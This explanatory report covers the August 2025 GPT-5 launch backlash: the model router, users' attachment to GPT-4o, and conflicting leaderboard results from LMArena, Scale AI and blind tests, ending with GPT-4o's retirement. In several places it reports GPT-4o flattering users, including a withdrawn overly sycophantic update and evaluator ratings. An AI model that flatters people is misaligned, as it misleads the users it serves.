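In ChatGPT, the name GPT-5 covered several models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) described a "unified system" in which a router chose between a quick answer and longer thinking for each message. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called the old menu of models a "very confusing mess", according to *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025). Willison saw the point of replacing the menu, since many people had only used the default, GPT-4o, and had missed a year of progress.

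The router failed on the first day. In a post on 8 August, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman wrote that it had been out of service for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 therefore "seemed way dumber". He promised to adjust how the router chose between models, show users which model was answering, and make it easier for them to turn on reasoning manually.

Even when the router worked, people were unsure what they were getting. Anand Chowdhary, a startup founder, told Goldman, "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken." 9to5Mac reported that paid users could select GPT-5 Thinking themselves, but free users dropped to the smaller GPT-5 mini once they reached their limit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported that some users suspected the router was sending their questions to cheaper models.

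Users also complained that GPT-5 was cold and "robotic", according to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*. One person, who had thought of GPT-4.5 as a friend, was upset to get a one-sentence reply. The change in tone was partly deliberate. OpenAI regarded the flattery that some users missed as a fault, and in April it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. It trained GPT-5 to flatter less and use fewer emoji, and reported that sycophantic answers had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%.

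On 8 August Altman said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that their GPT-5 limits would double. Over the weekend he added that paid users should expect 3,000 reasoning messages a week. By 12 August GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paid users, who could also switch on o3 and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.5 returned only for the expensive Pro plan because running it took so much computing power. Free users did not get GPT-4o back. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, and later in August OpenAI said it would make GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier".

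### The favorable reviews

GPT-5 also had many admirers, especially among programmers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) quotes the makers of the coding tool Cursor, who called it the smartest model they had used, and the web company Vercel, which called it the best AI model for building the visible part of a website. OpenAI chose which partners to quote, so their praise can't show what the average developer thought. Goldman reported that some developers complained of worse performance.

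Independent reviewers also liked GPT-5. Android Authority asked GPT-5 and GPT-4o for the same web app, and GPT-5's looked like a real website while GPT-4o's looked like a starting point. That fits GPT-5's large WebDev lead on LMArena. A reviewer in Tom's Guide's *GPT-5 vs GPT-4* preferred GPT-5 even for emotional support and creative writing, the two areas where its critics missed GPT-4o most. VentureBeat reported that Willison, who had early access, had not noticed any hallucinations in his own use.

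Enthusiasts and critics often wanted different things. One Reddit user whom Willison quoted agreed that GPT-5 was stronger at coding and complex reasoning, but relied on GPT-4o for creative work, roleplay and emotional nuance. Willison, who mainly used ChatGPT for research and code, admitted that he would not know how to test for emotional nuance.

### Who complained, and about what?

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work, including 6% that did both. Lai also found that posts about losing the choice of model tended to mention users' rights, and argued that the forced switch had turned private grievances into a collective protest. This association doesn't establish that the lack of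 choice caused the protest.

The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, all of which used a campaign hashtag. They show what the campaigners cared about, but not how common those views were among ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers a much larger set of about 57,400 classified posts, but these also came from the Keep4o movement. About 15% described experiences with GPT-4o, and another 15% concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company.

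The reaction extended beyond English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and an English-speaking user who said losing GPT-4o felt like losing a companion. It also quotes more ordinary complaints, including that the new model struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself.

No published survey of ordinary ChatGPT users from that week shows what share disliked GPT-5. The size of the protest and how quickly OpenAI backed down are enough to say that many did, but "most" would be a guess.

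### Did voters and users meet different models?

ChatGPT users and LMArena voters were largely judging different systems. LMArena's first-place model was the reasoning model gpt-5-high. According to OpenAI's page for developers, GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a system of reasoning models, non-reasoning models and a router, while the version for developers was the reasoning model alone. LMArena's voters therefore never used the router, so its failure could not have lost GPT-5 any votes.

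When the router chose a quick answer, the ChatGPT user got gpt-5-chat, which OpenAI describes as the non-reasoning model used in ChatGPT. But Arena's changelog entry of 15 August 2025 lists gpt-5-chat among three "reasoning models" running at the highest setting. The entry is probably wrong, since OpenAI built the model and only the other two models listed have "high" in their names.

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, thought this mixture was the main problem. In a post that Willison (2025) quoted, he complained that someone who asks "GPT-5" a question sometimes gets the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, even within one conversation. He cited a ranking by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, in which GPT-5 came first at its high reasoning setting but below the older GPT-4.1 at its minimal setting. The comparison is a little unfair to ChatGPT,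 because OpenAI states that GPT-5 with minimal reasoning is a different model from gpt-5-chat.

LMArena voters rated gpt-5-chat lower than gpt-5-high. On the text leaderboard of 17 October 2025, gpt-5-chat ranked 10th, while the March 2025 version of GPT-4o shared second place with gpt-5-high. GPT-4o ranked higher than gpt-5-chat in four of the seven text categories on LMArena's overview page, tied with it in two, and ranked lower in one. On the vision leaderboard, GPT-4o scored 1234 and gpt-5-chat 1212, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 53% for GPT-4o.

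So people who didn't know which model they were judging also tended to prefer GPT-4o to its replacement. This is good evidence that the complaints were about more than nostalgia. However, OpenAI updated GPT-4o during 2025, so the version users lost in August may have differed from the March version.

Surge AI, which sells human evaluations to AI developers, compared the two models on the kind of conversation that the protesters cared about. It paid 490 evaluators to hold 850 conversations on topics such as life advice, venting and casual chat, without telling them which model was which. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of cases and gpt-5-chat in 43%, with 9% undecided. Surge AI called this a "clear preference", but if evaluators had no overall preference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight.

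In their comments, the evaluators praised GPT-4o's casual phrasing and emoji. More of them found GPT-5 robotic, though they flagged both models as robotic in over half of the conversations. GPT-5 asked more follow-up questions, which some evaluators liked, but it tended to phrase them the same way. The evaluators marked GPT-4o as sycophantic in 9% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2%. One evaluator who had asked about a lack of success in dating preferred GPT-5 because it gave practical suggestions, while GPT-4o mostly offered reassurance.

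In a blind test on an anonymous developer's website, however, visitors compared answers from GPT-4o and gpt-5-chat, and a slight majority of those who posted their results had preferred GPT-5, VentureBeat reported. This is weak evidence because people chose whether to post. The developer had also told both models to write short answers without formatting so that people wouldn't recognize them, which removed part of the style that GPT-4o's fans enjoyed.

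Together, these tests suggest that GPT-4o had a small advantage over gpt-5-chat, at most a few wins in every hundred comparisons. That explains why gpt-5-high's first place was a poor guide to what ChatGPT users would think, but not why some of them were heartbroken.

### Another leaderboard, the opposite order

LMArena's voters preferred the reasoning version of GPT-5 to the chat version, but voters on a rival leaderboard run by the data company Scale AI preferred the chat version. That leaderboard collects votes by showing people two alternative answers between turns of their ordinary conversations with AI models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* reports that gpt-5-chat shared first place there with Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reasoning model ranked 14th at its low setting, 19th at medium and 21st at high, where it tied for last among 22 models.

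Scale AI's voters were unenthusiastic about reasoning in general, although Scale AI presented the GPT-5 result as a surprise about that model. The table compares five models with and without reasoning on both leaderboards. For GPT-5, these versions are gpt-5-high (with reasoning) and gpt-5-chat (without).

| Model | LMArena text rank, without reasoning | LMArena text rank, with reasoning | Showdown rank, without reasoning | Showdown rank, with reasoning |
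|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 13 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39 | 29 | 4 | 11 |

In all five cases, the reasoning version ranked higher on LMArena and lower on Showdown, though ranks on the two leaderboards aren't directly comparable because LMArena's was several times as long. GPT-5 is the most extreme example of a wider disagreement between the two groups of voters.

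Scale AI checked some possible reasons for GPT-5's poor standing. GPT-5 did not do clearly better on coding prompts. The high setting ranked 18th on code and 17th on everything else. Correcting for length and formatting also made little difference. Scale AI then asked paid annotators to write prompts to compare GPT-5 with 12 other models, in case people judged differently when they were in the middle of their own work. GPT-5 still lost to 11 of the 12. It won only 26% of its decisive comparisons with Claude Opus 4.1, which had the same score as gpt-5-high on LMArena's text board in October.

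Scale AI reported 846 comparisons in the text of its article on this experiment, but the numbers in its table add up to 918. Each opponent faced GPT-5 only 55 to 84 times, too few to show whether GPT-5 was better or worse than o3, Llama 4 Maverick or o4-mini. GPT-5 lost to the Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini models too heavily for luck to explain. Scale AI competes with LMArena and benefits if people think existing rankings miss something, but it published results that were awkward for its own leaderboard too, since they conflict with nearly every other test of GPT-5. It also acknowledged that OpenAI had built the reasoning model mainly for coding and for agents, which carry out long tasks on their own.

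The follow-up experiment makes it unlikely that the setting alone explains the difference. The two sites' voters may ask different questions or have different tastes, and neither group is a representative sample of ChatGPT users. Showdown's users rated gpt-5-chat, ChatGPT's new default, as highly as any model they tried, which complicates the case against it. But Scale AI's comparison of 22 models didn't include GPT-4o, so its voters never chose between GPT-4o and gpt-5-chat, which was the choice that mattered to the protesters.

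### Can people prefer a model and still be unhappy with it?

A vote for the better of two answers doesn't show whether the winner was good enough, or better than what the voter was used to. If voters became equally dissatisfied with every model, the models' ranking would not change and their Arena scores would not have to fall.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that LMArena voters became more likely to reject both answers even when the models stayed the same. They studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, from an average of 17%. In 14 pairs that voters often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

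Voters' relative preferences were much steadier. During 2024, when they cast most of the votes, the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of decisive votes. Chen and colleagues also looked for other causes of the rise. It persisted for simple English prompts, for models with publicly available weights, and during periods when the site's design didn't change. It also appeared among returning voters, identified by network address, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023. The most likely reason is that people's standards rose as better models appeared.

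A model can therefore rank first on a leaderboard and still disappoint its users. GPT-5's name and publicity had raised expectations. William Falcon, head of Lightning AI, told Goldman that people were upset because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was "not noticeably better".

But rising standards can't fully explain the backlash of August 2025. Chen and colleagues' data end a year before GPT-5's release and show a gradual change, whereas this backlash began within hours. More importantly, people whose standards have risen should be less satisfied with old models too, yet the protesters wanted an old model back.

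Habit and attachment seem to explain that demand better. Someone who has spent a year learning how to get good results from GPT-4o can no longer use that skill when the model disappears, even if the new one is better on average. A creative professional in Lai's sample called the sudden loss a "huge blow to business". Anonymous battles exclude these factors by design, because visitors have no history with "Model A" and can't miss it later. According to Platformer, Altman wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology, and that it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models users depended on for their work.

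The forced switch also explains why users protested when they did. GPT-4o had ranked below newer models on LMArena for months without protest from its users, because they could still use it. If OpenAI had changed the tone less and kept the old model in the menu, users would probably have complained only mildly.

### What became of GPT-4o

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model on 13 February. The company said that it had used the feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

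That figure understates how many people liked the model in August, because free users couldn't choose it and paid users had had five months to try its successors. It does suggest that the committed group was a small part of ChatGPT's audience, though 0.1% of the 700 million weekly users at GPT-5's launch would still be 700,000 people.

The announcement set off a second backlash, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributed partly to the newer model's comparatively cold personality. This time OpenAI went ahead with retiring GPT-4o, as its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms. It also retired GPT-5's Instant and Thinking versions from ChatGPT on the same day.

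Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, and some of its supporters did too. In October 2026 they were asking OpenAI to release the model's weights so that people could keep using it without the company's support, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. OpenAI planned to withdraw the original May 2024 version from the API on 23 October. The remaining GPT-4o models are due to follow on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).
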